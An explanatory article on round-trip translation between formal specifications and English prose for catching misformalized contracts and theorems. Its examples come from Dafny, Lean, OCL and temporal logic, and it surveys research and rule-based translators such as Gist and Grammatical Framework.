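# Round-trip translation between formal specifications and natural language

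## What is a round trip between a specification and prose, and what should it catch?

Formal verification means giving a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification. Somebody (these days often a language model) had to write that specification in a formal language, starting from an ordinary sentence about what the program is for. If that step goes wrong, the proof remains valid but proves the wrong thing. Round-trip translation is one way to look for such errors. You translate the formal statement back into prose, perhaps formalize that prose again, and compare the result with the original. Machine translation researchers use the same method to estimate quality when they have no reference translation. Here it applies to program contracts, statutes written in logic, and theorems stated for a computer to check.

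### A contract and its verifier

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, use a small Dafny method as their running example. Slightly reworded and without its body, it looks like this:

```
// Finds the largest number in an array.
method Largest(numbers: array<int>) returns (top: int)
  requires numbers.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < numbers.Length ==> numbers[i] <= top
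  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < numbers.Length && numbers[i] == top
```

The comment on the first line is the requirement, an English statement of what somebody wants. The `requires` line is a precondition, which the caller meets by supplying a non-empty array. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions. The first guarantees that `top` is at least as large as every element, and the second guarantees that `top` occurs in the array. The preconditions and postconditions together form the contract, which is the method's formal specification.

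The verifier turns the contract and the body into logical formulas that must all hold if every run from a legal input is to end in a legal output. Dafny negates each formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a formula over integers, arrays and similar types. If no values satisfy the negation, the original formula holds for every possible input. If some values do, the solver can return them as a counterexample. The solver sometimes stops without an answer, in which case even a correct program fails to verify.

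In proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, by contrast, the user states a theorem and builds a proof with commands called tactics, and the assistant checks the steps. The theorem statement serves the same purpose as a contract in Dafny, whether it is about a program or about prime numbers. Once the assistant has checked the proof, a person still has to read the statement but not the proof.

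### The empty list

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, explain the problem with a sorting program. The requirement is to sort a list, and the specification demands that the output be in increasing order. In Dafny:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

This program discards its input and returns an empty list, yet it passes verification. The solver looks for two positions in the output that are out of order, and an empty list has no positions. The contract lacks a second postcondition, `multiset(r) == multiset(s)`, which requires the output to contain the same items as the input. The verifier worked correctly, but its only inputs are the contract and the body, not the English sentence. Amster and colleagues connect this to the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 distinction between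 building the product right (verification), which is all a verifier checks, and building the right product (validation).

A real example comes from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), in which language models were given formal specifications and wrote code with proofs. One Lean task, taken from an earlier benchmark, was meant to describe a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Its key clause was that, for every x, x is in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. A model wrote a function that returned the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof. When the result is empty, both sides of the "exactly when" are false for every x, since nothing is in an empty list and so nothing occurs once in it. Any sorted selection from the input without repeats would also satisfy the clause. The mistake is easy to miss because the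 clause mentions everything it should.

Some faults in a specification show up in the formal text alone. The Dafny project's blog warns that verification can give a false sense of security, and describes checks for assumptions that contradict one another (from which anything can be proved), assumptions that no proof needed, and code that the specification leaves unconstrained. These checks are worth switching on. But the sorting contract contains no contradiction and nothing redundant, so you can only find its fault if you know it was meant to specify a sort.

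Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successful outputs for each language and data source, and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The sample is small, at most about 125 outputs by the benchmark's count of sources. It probably also contains a larger share of weak specifications than the benchmark does, because it includes only tasks where a model succeeded, and weak specifications are easier to satisfy. Some of the poor translations were from one formal language to another, such as from Dafny to Verus (a verifier for Rust), so the 15% is not an error rate for turning English into logic.

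In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) measured that rate more directly. They asked models to write Verus specifications for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, made the specifications executable, and ran them against the site's tests and against inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's solutions. The best model got 77.8% of the tasks right. Other frontier models got between 51.1% and 57.8%, and often failed on problems they could solve correctly in code. Passing a finite set of tests does not prove a specification correct, so the true rates are, if anything, lower.

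Agarwal and colleagues also give a usable definition of the thing all this is about. A specification is faithful if it accepts exactly the behaviour that the requirement allows. If it is too weak, a wrong program may verify; if it is too strong, a correct program may fail to. (Much of the literature says "sound" and "complete" instead, but Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound when it lets no wrong behaviour through, while others use the word for one that rejects no right behaviour.) Their illustration is a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array, where the answer should be −1 if the number is absent. They list four ways to get it wrong:

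- The precondition demands a strictly increasing array, and so rules out legal inputs with repeated values.
- The precondition forgets to demand sorting at all.
- The postcondition has no case for −1.
- The postcondition accepts any position of the number, not just the leftmost.

Each of these is a misformalization, a well-formed formal statement that does not mean what its requirement means. Translated into English, each differs from its requirement by a few words. A round trip should catch these errors.

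### Why no program can settle the match

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, argues that no algorithm can check a specification against the intent behind it, because the intent exists only in natural language. A program can be checked against a specification mechanically because both are formal objects. To check the specification against the requirement in the same way, you would first have to formalize the requirement, which is the step in doubt. Better language models will make fewer mistakes in this comparison, but their answers will still be judgments.

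A requirement can have more than one meaning. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], dropping every number that repeats. Each reading has a good contract, and only the user knows which one is right. In the data that Lahiri examined in 2024, GPT-4 formalized the first reading where the task intended the second.

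Careful human readers can also miss a weak contract. The same data contained a contract, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two arrays share. Its main clause was that if a value is in the result, then it is in both arrays. Human reviewers had labelled this contract strong, the best of their three grades. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the result should be 4 and 5, but the contract also accepts 4 alone or an empty list. Changing `==>` (implies) to `<==>` (if and only if) fixes this. Of the 64 contracts that Lahiri's tool could check, at least three with the top label were too weak in this way.

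Lahiri found these by taking test cases with known outputs, altering the outputs, and checking whether the contract still accepted them. This method works well when tests exist, but many requirements, such as statutes and new theorems, come without any. The alternative that takes the least work is a direct judge, a language model that reads the requirement and the specification together and says whether they agree. However, the one that Agarwal and colleagues tried missed 26% of the failures that their tests caught. Round trips also need no tests or reference answer, and they at least require a person or model to write down what the formula means.

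### Four kinds of loop

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses a notation that covers most variants of the round trip. The first step, T1, formalizes the requirement x as a formula, y = T1(x), which is called autoformalization when a machine does it. The second step, T2, translates the formula back into prose, x′ = T2(y). The third, T3, formalizes that prose as a second formula, y′ = T3(x′). T1 and T3 do the same kind of job, but naming them separately makes it possible to say which one failed. Each step can be done by a language model, a rule-based program or a person. Amrollahi and colleagues require that no memory pass between the steps, because a translator that remembered x while formalizing x′ could copy its first answer.

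| Loop | What it compares | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose comparison | x with T2(y) | A requirement, a formula, and something that can judge English: a person or a model | An opinion, ideally with the mismatch named |
| Formula comparison | y with T3(T2(y)) | A formula, a fixed vocabulary of symbols for both formalizations, and an equivalence checker | "Equivalent", or a counterexample |
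| Loop from a known formula | y with T3(T2(y)), where a generator made y | A formula generator and an equivalence checker | A score for the translator |
| Three-way cross-check | Docstring, contract and code, in pairs | All three texts, a verifier, and a model to regenerate each from the others | Accept or reject |

Prose comparison can be done by hand. A faithful back-translator turns the sorting contract into something like "the output is in increasing order", and a reader who compares that with "sort the list" may notice that half the requirement is missing. As Amrollahi and colleagues point out, no decision procedure exists for whether one English text supports another. The verdict is therefore always an estimate, whether it comes from a person, a general language model, or a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text entails or contradicts another. The back-translator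 can also interpret a faulty specification too charitably. For example, "The result contains each element of the input exactly once" is a natural paraphrase of the faulty Lean clause about sorting and removing duplicates, and it matches the requirement, but it misdescribes the clause.

Comparing formulas removes the need for a judge of English. An SMT solver tests whether y and y′ are equivalent by searching for a case in which they differ. If no such case exists, they are equivalent, and if one does, the solver can produce one. This is a much better kind of answer than a judge's, but it doesn't show whether y captures the requirement x, because x is not part of the comparison. In the sorting contract, for example, the formula becomes "the output is in increasing order", the sentence becomes the same formula again, and the solver correctly finds the two equivalent. If T2 and T3 were flawless,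 the comparison would miss every mistake made at T1. It can expose an error in T1 only when a later step fails to reproduce that error, for example because the model translates an odd formula as if it had the usual meaning.

Amrollahi and colleagues call agreement necessary but not sufficient. They warn that the loop can settle on a formula that is stable but wrong, and they use an NLI model to compare x with x′ as a separate check. However, agreement is necessary only for the loop as a whole to be correct. If T1 was right and T2 garbled the result, the formulas will disagree even though y is faithful.

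A round trip can also start from a known formula. In *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) generate formulas at random from a grammar, have a model translate each into English and then back into logic, and use a theorem prover to check that the two formulas are equivalent. In one of their examples, the formula is "p1 and p2 and p1", where p1 stands for rain today and p2 for sun yesterday. The model writes that it was sunny yesterday while it is raining today, then translates this back as "p1 and p2". A prover can confirm at once that the two formulas are equivalent, whereas judging whether the English sentence matches the original formula would be harder. Because the starting formula is its own reference, this test measures how well a model translates, but not whether a particular contract is the one someone wanted.

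Karia and colleagues also work out when such a loop passes a bad translation. The model has to put the formula into English wrongly, then formalize the English wrongly, and the second mistake has to land on a formula equivalent to the original. If p_I and p_A are the chances of getting each direction right, and p_H is the chance of that lucky landing, they put the probability at

(1 − p_I)(1 − p_A) p_H.

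If each direction is right 90% of the time and two errors cancel out one time in ten (p_H = 0.1), the chance that a round trip hides an error is one in a thousand. The reassurance depends on p_H being small. It probably is for a random formula, because the model has nothing familiar to fall back on. But a model that reads a muddled description of sorting a list may well write down the standard contract anyway. If the same model wrote both translations, its mistakes may be related in other ways too.

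Sun and colleagues introduced a three-way cross-check with Clover. It adds the code as a third text, so an error has to pass several comparisons instead of one to go undetected.

Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, caution that success on the round trip is not always a reliable proxy for a correct forward translation. Its reliability depends on how often the loop finds a disagreement when the specification is unfaithful (d) and how often it does so when the specification is faithful (f). Suppose, with invented numbers, that one specification in ten is unfaithful, d is 50% and f is 10%. Then a little over a third of the disagreements are real errors, which is quite good for a check that takes little effort. Among the specifications that pass, the share that are unfaithful falls from 10% to just under 6%. Now suppose the translators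 tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so that d is also only 10%. The loop still flags some specifications and passes others, but 10% of those that pass are unfaithful, the same share as before the check. Any such loop therefore needs to be tested both for whether its disagreements point to real errors and for whether a specification that passes is more likely to be faithful.

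## How were specifications paraphrased in English before language models?

Programs have translated formal specifications into English since at least 1982. They use fixed rules that fill in an English pattern for each construct of the formal language. Such programs can serve as T2, the step from formula back to prose, although they have no information about what the formula's author intended. Their builders usually wanted to let customers read specifications, and finding errors was a secondary benefit.

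### A harbour with one pier

Gist was a specification language developed at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. In *GIST English Generator*, Swartout (1982) wrote that Gist specifications, like those in every other formal language, were unreadable, and gave six reasons: strange syntax, no redundancy, no thematic order, hidden interactions between distant parts, no record of why anything is there, and reliance on text alone. The English generator addressed the first two problems and part of the third.

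*Tools for Specification Validation and Understanding* (Balzer, Cohen and Swartout, 1983) describes a program that paraphrased specifications in English in three passes. The first turned the specification into a case grammar representation, which records who does what to what. The second merged neighbouring sentences, and the third wrote out the English. The specifier had to add a few grammatical notes by hand, such as one marking the attribute `Handle` as a verb, so that the program would write "Each pier handles a cargo". Balzer and colleagues kept these notes few, partly because a translation made with little help is more likely to reflect the specification accurately.

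In one example, a Gist specification for a harbour manager contained the line `type port(Pier | pier ::unique)`. The paraphrase included the sentence "Each port has one pier", and a later sentence said that each pier had one slip. The specification's author saw at once that this was wrong, because ports should have several piers and piers several slips. The mistake isn't visible in the formal line, where `::unique` means that each pier belongs to one port. Gist assumes by default that each port has one pier, and the paraphrase revealed this default because the English sentence had to state a number.

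The same paraphrase contained a worse problem. You could move a ship to pier p only if p was the pier of the manager's port and the ship's berth was the slip of that pier. With one pier per port and one slip per pier, the only ship you could move to p was one already there. Every sentence was accurate, but you had to combine several from different paragraphs to notice the problem.

Swartout had listed such interactions among the reasons specifications are hard to read, and paraphrasing line by line does not remove them. Balzer and colleagues therefore built a second tool, a symbolic evaluator, which runs a specification on unspecified inputs and reports the consequences. One test, for a machine that sorts parcels, required moving "a box" without specifying which one. The evaluator identified the box by ruling out the other one, since moving that one would have blocked a switch that the next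 step had to set.

Balzer and colleagues had expected the English paraphrases to help people who didn't know Gist. They were surprised that experienced specifiers also found errors with them. They report this from experience and don't count the errors that readers found or missed.

### From a syntax tree to a sentence

The Grammatical Framework (GF) is a programming language for writing grammars. A GF grammar has one abstract syntax, which defines the possible trees, and any number of concrete syntaxes, each a set of rules for writing those trees in one language. In *An Authoring Tool for Informal and Formal Requirements Specifications* (2002), Hähnle, Johannisson and Ranta wrote one concrete syntax for English and another for the Object Constraint Language (OCL). OCL adds contracts to diagrams in UML, a standard notation for designing object-oriented software. They planned to build the tool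 into KeY, a project to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering.

One of their examples is a queue of integers with an operation `getFirst`, which returns the first element. Its postcondition in OCL is:

```
result = self.asSequence()->first
```

Here `self` is the queue, `asSequence()` converts it to OCL's standard list type, and `->first` takes the first item. With the type information left out, the tree is:

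```
equals
├── result
└── first
    └── asSequence
        └── self (a Queue)
```

Each node has one rule per language. In simplified form:

| Node | OCL rule | English rule |
|---|---|---|
| `self`, for a Queue | `self` | the queue |
| `asSequence(x)` | `x.asSequence()` | x |
| `first(x)` | `x->first` | the first element of x |
| `result` | `result` | the result |
| `equals(a, b)` | `a = b` | a is equal to b |

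The program translates the tree from the bottom up. `self` becomes "the queue". The conversion adds no words, because Hähnle and colleagues thought it of little interest in English. `first` gives "the first element of the queue", and `equals` joins the two sides into "the result is equal to the first element of the queue". Applying the OCL column to the same tree gives back the original formula.

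Ranta (2026), in *Symbolic Informalization*, writes the principle as an equation, with a star for the text that a rule or a tree produces:

(f t₁ … tₙ)* = f* t₁* … tₙ*

The text of a tree depends only on the rule for its top node and the texts of its parts, a property called compositionality. The text of a part can carry grammatical labels as well as words. For example, the rule that produces "x is even" has to produce "x and y are even" for a plural subject, so each noun phrase carries a label for singular or plural. French also needs labels for gender, and German needs labels for case.

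OCL lets writers omit parts of an expression, which a program must restore before it can build a syntax tree. Johannisson's *Disambiguating Implicit Constructions in OCL* gives rules for this. In a constraint on a class Person, `age >= 0` is short for `self.age >= 0`. In `collection->collect(attr)`, however, `attr` might be an attribute of `self` or of each member of the collection. If both readings have valid types, Johannisson's checker rejects the constraint, whereas a language model would probably pick one reading.

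### A PIN check and a cash machine

In *Translating OCL to Natural Language* (2005), Burke and Johannisson tried the method on specifications that other people had written for the programming interface of Java Card (a version of Java for smart cards). For an operation that checks a PIN, the original system turned one postcondition into a single sentence with six conditions, three results and seven "and"s.

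A compositional rule has access only to the texts of a node's parts, so it cannot reorganize the parts. Burke and Johannisson added a separate program that first rearranged the tree, turning a chain of nested `and` nodes into one list, which the grammar then printed as bullet points. Another program made vocabulary from the names in the class diagram. It turned `isValidated` into "is validated" without help, but it turned `maxTries` into "max tries" until somebody changed the rule to produce "maximum number of tries". Burke and Johannisson judged the result acceptable to a human reader, but they report no test with readers.

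The following year Heldal and Johannisson, in *Customer Validation of Formal Contracts*, proposed that customers should approve contracts by reading the English. They wrote the contracts in the customer's vocabulary of cards, accounts and balances. This is the postcondition for withdrawing cash, with `customer.account.balance` shortened to `balance`:

```
post: if amount <= balance
      then balance = balance@pre - amount and result = true
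      else balance = balance@pre and result = false
```

In the English version, if the amount is at most the balance, the balance "is decremented by amount" and the result is true. Otherwise the balance does not change and the result is false. Most customers would approve this description, even though the contract is wrong.

In an OCL postcondition, a plain name stands for the value after the operation, and `@pre` marks the value before it. The first line therefore compares the amount with the balance after the operation. Suppose the balance is 100 and the customer asks for 80. If the machine pays, the balance is 20, which is less than 80, so the `else` branch applies and requires an unchanged balance. If the machine refuses, the balance is still 100, which is more than 80, so the `then` branch applies and requires a balance of 20. No outcome satisfies the contract. The same is true of any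 withdrawal of more than half the balance, up to the full balance. The first line should use `balance@pre`.

The clumsier wording of 2002 would have made the customer more likely to ask which balance the first line means. Hähnle and colleagues translated `@pre` as "at the start of the operation", so the text would have had "the balance" in one place and "the balance at the start of the operation" in another. "Decremented by amount" reads much better, but it removes that contrast.

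Heldal and Johannisson thought the style of these texts might confuse real customers and planned to test how they react, but report no results. The evaluation by Hähnle and colleagues is their own list of advantages and limitations, with no outside readers. This work shows that the translation is feasible, but it doesn't measure how often a customer who reads the English would catch a wrong contract.

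### Restricted English as the starting point

Another approach is to restrict the English that specification writers use. A controlled natural language is a subset of English with a fixed grammar and vocabulary, small enough for a program to parse reliably. *Attempto Controlled English (ACE)* (Fuchs and Schwitter, 1996) describes one for software requirements. The user writes requirements in ACE, a parser translates them into logic, and the system returns a paraphrase, also in ACE, that shows how it parsed each sentence.

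In ordinary English, "The customer enters a card with a code" could mean that the code is on the card or that the customer types it. Attempto Controlled English (ACE) always attaches a phrase like "with a code" to the verb, and the paraphrase marks this with brackets, as in "the customer {enters a card with a code}". A writer has to put "a card that carries a code" if the code is on the card, or "a card and a code" if the customer enters both.

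Both translations in this round trip follow fixed rules, and the paraphrase is meant to show the author which reading the parser chose. To use it, authors have to avoid words such as "might" and "must", write only in the present tense, and learn the rules before they start. The paraphrase helps only if they notice when a bracket is in the wrong place.

NASA's FRET uses a similar approach for requirements on systems that run over time, such as autopilots. Its language, FRETish, has several fields, including the mode in which a requirement applies, its timing and the required response. An author might write that in cruising mode the autopilot shall always satisfy "if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude". FRET translates this into temporal logic, which can express what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. The formula requires that, at every moment so far, if the aircraft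 was cruising and altitude hold was on, the autopilot was maintaining altitude.

According to *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, FRET also explains each requirement in prose and in a diagram, and lets the user simulate the formula to see whether it captures what they intended. Like the Gist evaluator, the simulator lets a user try a sequence of events that the explanation doesn't mention.

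### What fixed rules guarantee

A rule-based translator always gives the same text for the same formula, and you can look up the rule behind any phrase. But two different formulas can produce the same text. Because the English rule for `asSequence` adds nothing, a contract that compares the contents of two queues and one that checks whether the queues are the same object would both be translated as "the queue is equal to …". A mistake in a rule also appears in every translation that uses the rule.

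Fixed rules also don't make the text easy to read. Hähnle and colleagues note that GF's output has to follow the structure of the code, when one would like to rephrase and summarize. The output can leave the reader unsure where an "if" ends, which is one of several ways prose loses meaning. The phrase "is validated" comes from the name of a method, so it sounds equally reassuring whatever the method does.

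Ranta's current system, Informath, applies GF to theorem statements. It converts statements from the proof assistants Agda, Lean and Rocq into Dedukti, a minimal logical language, and then into English, French, German or Swedish. One output, which reads as if a person wrote it, introduces two odd integers, a and c, and ends, "Then ab + bc is even for all integers b."

Ranta presents Informath as a complement to language models. A language model may formalize a theorem unfaithfully, and it may also hallucinate when asked to explain the formal statement. Critics say that rule-based translators produce stiff prose, are hard to build, and must be written separately for each formal language. Dedukti largely removes the need for separate translators, because one set of English rules works for every proof assistant that connects to it. A GF library that covers the basic grammar of about 40 languages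 makes translators easier to build. Ranta accepts that fluency remains a research problem.

Other recent systems use fixed rules for part of the forward translation. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a language model converts the requirement to an intermediate tree, a program checks that the tree is well formed, and rules translate the tree into temporal logic. For safety-critical requirements, a person should also inspect a drawing of the tree. The rules cannot add an error of interpretation after this inspection, but the person has to read a diagram.

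Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, keep the principle that a back-translation should come from the formula alone. They work with signal temporal logic, which adds numerical thresholds and time limits, and they require these numbers to come from the formula, not from a guess about what the user meant. In one case, the user wanted a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The back-translation was "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds", and the user corrected it. In their experiments on 500 requirements, the back-translated explanations agreed with expert judgments in 99.5% of cases, while comparing the requirement directly with the formula reached at most 94.4%. This is good evidence for literal back-translation, at least for short formulas with a regular structure.

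A deterministic translator is most useful as T2 in prose comparison. GF grammars can in principle run in both directions, so you could use the same one for T3, but there would be little point because, unless the English was ambiguous, T3 would return the original formula whether or not it was faithful.

A language model might describe the faulty Lean clause about sorting and removing duplicates as if it meant what its author wanted. A rule-based translator would produce something like "for every x, x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and x occurs once in the result". The reader still has to work out what is wrong with that, but the translator has no representation of removing duplicates, so it cannot describe the intended clause instead of the faulty one.

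## Which parts of a specification's meaning does prose lose?

A back-translation can be fluent and contain nothing false, yet still fit two different formulas. A more exact sentence fixes this if the translation introduced the ambiguity. But if the requirement was ambiguous before anyone formalized it, no translation can resolve the ambiguity, and the requirement's author has to choose the meaning.

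### One server or many

Take the sentence "every request is handled by a server". It fits two formulas:

∀r ∃s Handles(s, r)

∃s ∀r Handles(s, r)

Longer sentences distinguish the ∀∃ formula from the ∃∀ formula in prose. The ∀∃ formula becomes "each request has a server, and different requests may have different servers", and the ∃∀ formula becomes "there is one server that handles every request". If server A handles only request 1 and server B handles only request 2, the ∀∃ formula is true and the ∃∀ formula is false.

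The short sentence can make a formula comparison reject a faithful specification or accept a wrong one. Suppose the author wants a single server for all requests, perhaps because it has to put them in order, and T1 correctly writes ∃∀. If T2 produces the short sentence and T3 reads it the more usual way, as ∀∃, the solver reports a difference although the specification is faithful. If T1 instead wrongly writes ∀∃ and T2 produces the same sentence, T3 turns it back into ∀∃ and the wrong specification passes. A theorem prover may not help either. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) lists quantifier scope among three main kinds of error in autoformalization, and notes that axioms with wrong quantifiers may still prove the theorem.

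People's knowledge of the world affects which reading of an ambiguous sentence they prefer. *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (Kamath, Schuster and colleagues, 2024) compares "Every conference attendee ate a Big Mac" with "Every conference attendee attended a networking event". The grammar is the same, but most readers imagine many burgers and one event. Kamath and colleagues took 153 ambiguous sentences from law-school admission puzzles, each with one reading that people clearly preferred, and asked models to choose between two paraphrases. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 98% of the time, compared with 90% for individual people. Given only the paraphrases, GPT-4 still scored 75%, so a model can do much of this task by picking the more plausible situation. That helps in conversation but is risky for a back-translator, because the formula may describe the less plausible situation.

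For language models, writing down both readings of an ambiguous sentence seems to be harder than choosing the popular one. In *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023), models that could produce one reading in logic mostly failed to produce the other. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weakness persists in newer models. It uses a logic that describes what a group of agents can bring about regardless of what the other agents do. One of its requirements, "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area", could be about each rover alone or about the rovers as a team. If two rovers are in a narrow corridor where either could push the other into a hazard, they can guarantee safety as a team, but neither can do so alone.

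The models were prompted to write out every reading. On the 187 test requirements with a single reading, accuracy was 0.85 to 0.88. On the 31 with two readings, the best score was 0.68, from GPT-5.4 with a few worked examples, and some small fine-tuned models scored about 0.3. Models usually failed by merging the two readings or giving only one. With 31 items, each score could be off by about 0.17 either way, so the ranking of the leading models is unreliable, but every model did worse on these items than on those with one reading.

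The loss also depends on the language of the prose. Most linguists hold that the Chinese for "every child climbed a tree" cannot mean that all the children climbed the same tree. But in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, Fang, Li and Cong (2025) cite experiments in which some speakers accepted that reading. They also found that language models mostly took "A child climbed every tree" to mean that different children climbed different trees, whereas people prefer the reading with a single child. This is weak evidence about current models, because the ones tested were old and small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

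### The edges of a range

English is often vague about the first case, the last case and the empty case. These examples are in Dafny:

| Formula | Fluent English | More exact English | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x < limit` | x is within the limit | x is less than the limit | x equals the limit |
| `forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] > 0` | The array contains positive numbers | Any elements the array has are greater than 0 | The empty array |
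| `forall i :: 0 < i < a.Length ==> a[i] != x` | x does not occur in the array | x does not occur after position 0 | a = [7], x = 7 |
| `name != null ==> name.Length <= 50` | The name has at most 50 characters | The name is null or has at most 50 characters | name is null |

The translation "x does not occur in the array" is wrong, not just vague, but the mistake is easy to make. Nearly every such formula starts from `0 <= i`, so a translator who knows the pattern may not notice that this one has `0 < i`.

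Research mathematics has the same problem. OpenAI published a paper proving that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, together with a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a solution up to order m using the derivatives of the input up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. "A few more derivatives of the input control those of the solution" describes both, but for a family of inputs whose derivatives have a common bound up to order m + 4 and no further, only the paper's version gives a bound. The Lean proof of the main theorem is still valid, but Lean has not checked the lemma as printed. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong.

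### Contracts that no input can meet

Some computer programs mark the end of a list with a zero. Here is an attempt to describe such lists:

```
requires |s| > 0 && s[|s|-1] == 0
requires forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> s[i] > 0
```

The specification requires the last element to be 0 and every element, including the last, to be greater than 0, so no list can satisfy it. The range in its second line should stop one place earlier. Fluent English hides this error, because [3, 5, 0] looks like a good example of "a list of positive numbers ending in a zero".

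Because the method has no legal inputs, Dafny will accept any body and any postcondition for it. People may notice the mistake only when they write verified code that calls the method and can't satisfy the preconditions.

A contradictory postcondition is dangerous when the method has no body yet, because Dafny then assumes the postcondition without proof. Dafny's blog gives the example of a method `Find`, which searches part of a sequence and guarantees `start < i < end` for its result i. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is impossible if a caller passes those values, even though "returns an index between start and end" sounds right. Dafny can prove anything about the result from this impossible guarantee. In the example, the caller searches [42, 43] for 43, and Dafny proves that the element found is 42.

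Dafny's optional check for contradictory assumptions can find these faults. It warns when the solver finishes a proof without using the statement it was supposed to prove. The check adds about 30% to verification time and can miss contradictions. Running it before any round trip makes sense because a fluent paraphrase is likely to make an impossible contract look sensible.

### "If valid"

A shop's program applies a discount:

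```
requires percent <= 100
ensures newPrice == price - price * percent / 100
```

"If the discount is valid, the method applies it to the price" is a natural summary, but it omits what counts as valid. The contract allows a discount of −20%, which raises a price of 50 to 60. If the summary were instead "The caller must supply a percentage of at most 100, which may be negative", somebody would probably add `0 <= percent` to the contract.

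The "if" also hides who has to do the checking. In the contract above, the caller must make sure that the percentage is at most 100, and Dafny rejects any call where it can't prove this. A different contract has no precondition and one conditional guarantee:

```
ensures percent <= 100 ==> newPrice == price - price * percent / 100
```

The same English sentence fits this contract, but now a caller may pass 150 and the method may return any price, because no clause covers that case. A back-translation should therefore list what the caller must supply separately from what the method guarantees, and should state what words such as "valid", "appropriate" and "well-formed" mean every time it uses them.

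### What stays the same

This method is meant to add one to a single element of an array:

```
method Increment(a: array<int>, k: int)
  requires 0 <= k < a.Length
  modifies a
  ensures a[k] == old(a[k]) + 1
```

`old(a[k])` is the value of the element before the method ran, and `modifies a` gives the method permission to change the array. "Adds one to the element at position k" describes the intention well. But the permission covers the whole array, and the postcondition mentions only one element. Starting from [4, 8] with k = 0, the method should produce [5, 8], but the contract also accepts [5, 0]. More exact English would be "the element at k goes up by one, and the other elements may change in any way". The missing frame condition is:

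```
ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && i != k ==> a[i] == old(a[i])
```

The position of a bracket matters too. Given `old(a)[k]` instead of `old(a[k])`, Dafny looks up the old reference to the array, which is the same as the new one, and then reads the current element. The postcondition then requires that element to equal itself plus one. The phrase "one more than the old array's element at k" could describe either version.

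People seldom mention what stays the same because listeners assume it. If you ask somebody to paint the door, you don't add that the windows should stay as they are. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that students carried this assumption into logic. Some wrote formulas about lights on a panel as if a light kept its state unless the formula specified a change, but the logic does not guarantee this.

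### Subtraction and division in Lean

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so subtraction stops there, and 3 − 5 is 0. In Lean's mathematical library, any real number divided by 0 is also 0. These conventions save users from proving side conditions at every step, but they change what some familiar-looking statements mean.

```
theorem A (n : ℕ) (h : n - 5 = 0) : n = 5
theorem B : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0
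```

A literal translation into prose can lose Lean's arithmetic conventions. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so "if n minus 5 is zero, then n is 5" is false, because n could be 3. The sentence sounds obviously true in prose, while "if n is at most 5, then n is 5" has the same meaning in Lean and is plainly wrong. Lean also defines 1/0 as 0, so it accepts a proof of "some real number has reciprocal zero" with x = 0, although that sentence is false in any textbook. An exact translation has to add "where 1/0 counts as 0".

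Theorem A will cause trouble when somebody tries to prove it, whereas theorem B is easy to prove and so more likely to go unnoticed. A literal, rule-based back-translator doesn't necessarily help. If it turns every minus sign into "minus", it will use the same word for subtraction on natural numbers and on integers, so its rules have to include the type.

### Words about time

Greenman and colleagues studied how people understand linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a run of a system as a sequence of states. They held four rounds of surveys over two years, with 90 students, 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and finally 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. From the second round on, participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether particular runs satisfied a formula. These were some of the misunderstandings:

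| Formula | Misreading | What it requires | Run that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Red until Blue` | Blue may never come on | Blue must come on at some point | Red stays on forever and Blue never comes on |
| `Red until Blue` | Red goes off when Blue comes on | Red may stay on | Both lights are on in the second state |
| `Red => after(after(after(Red)))` | Whenever Red is on, it is on again three states later | The rule applies to the first state only | Red is on in the second state only |
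| `always(Red => (after(not Red) and after(after(Red))))` | Red blinks forever | Red blinks forever once it has come on | Red never comes on |

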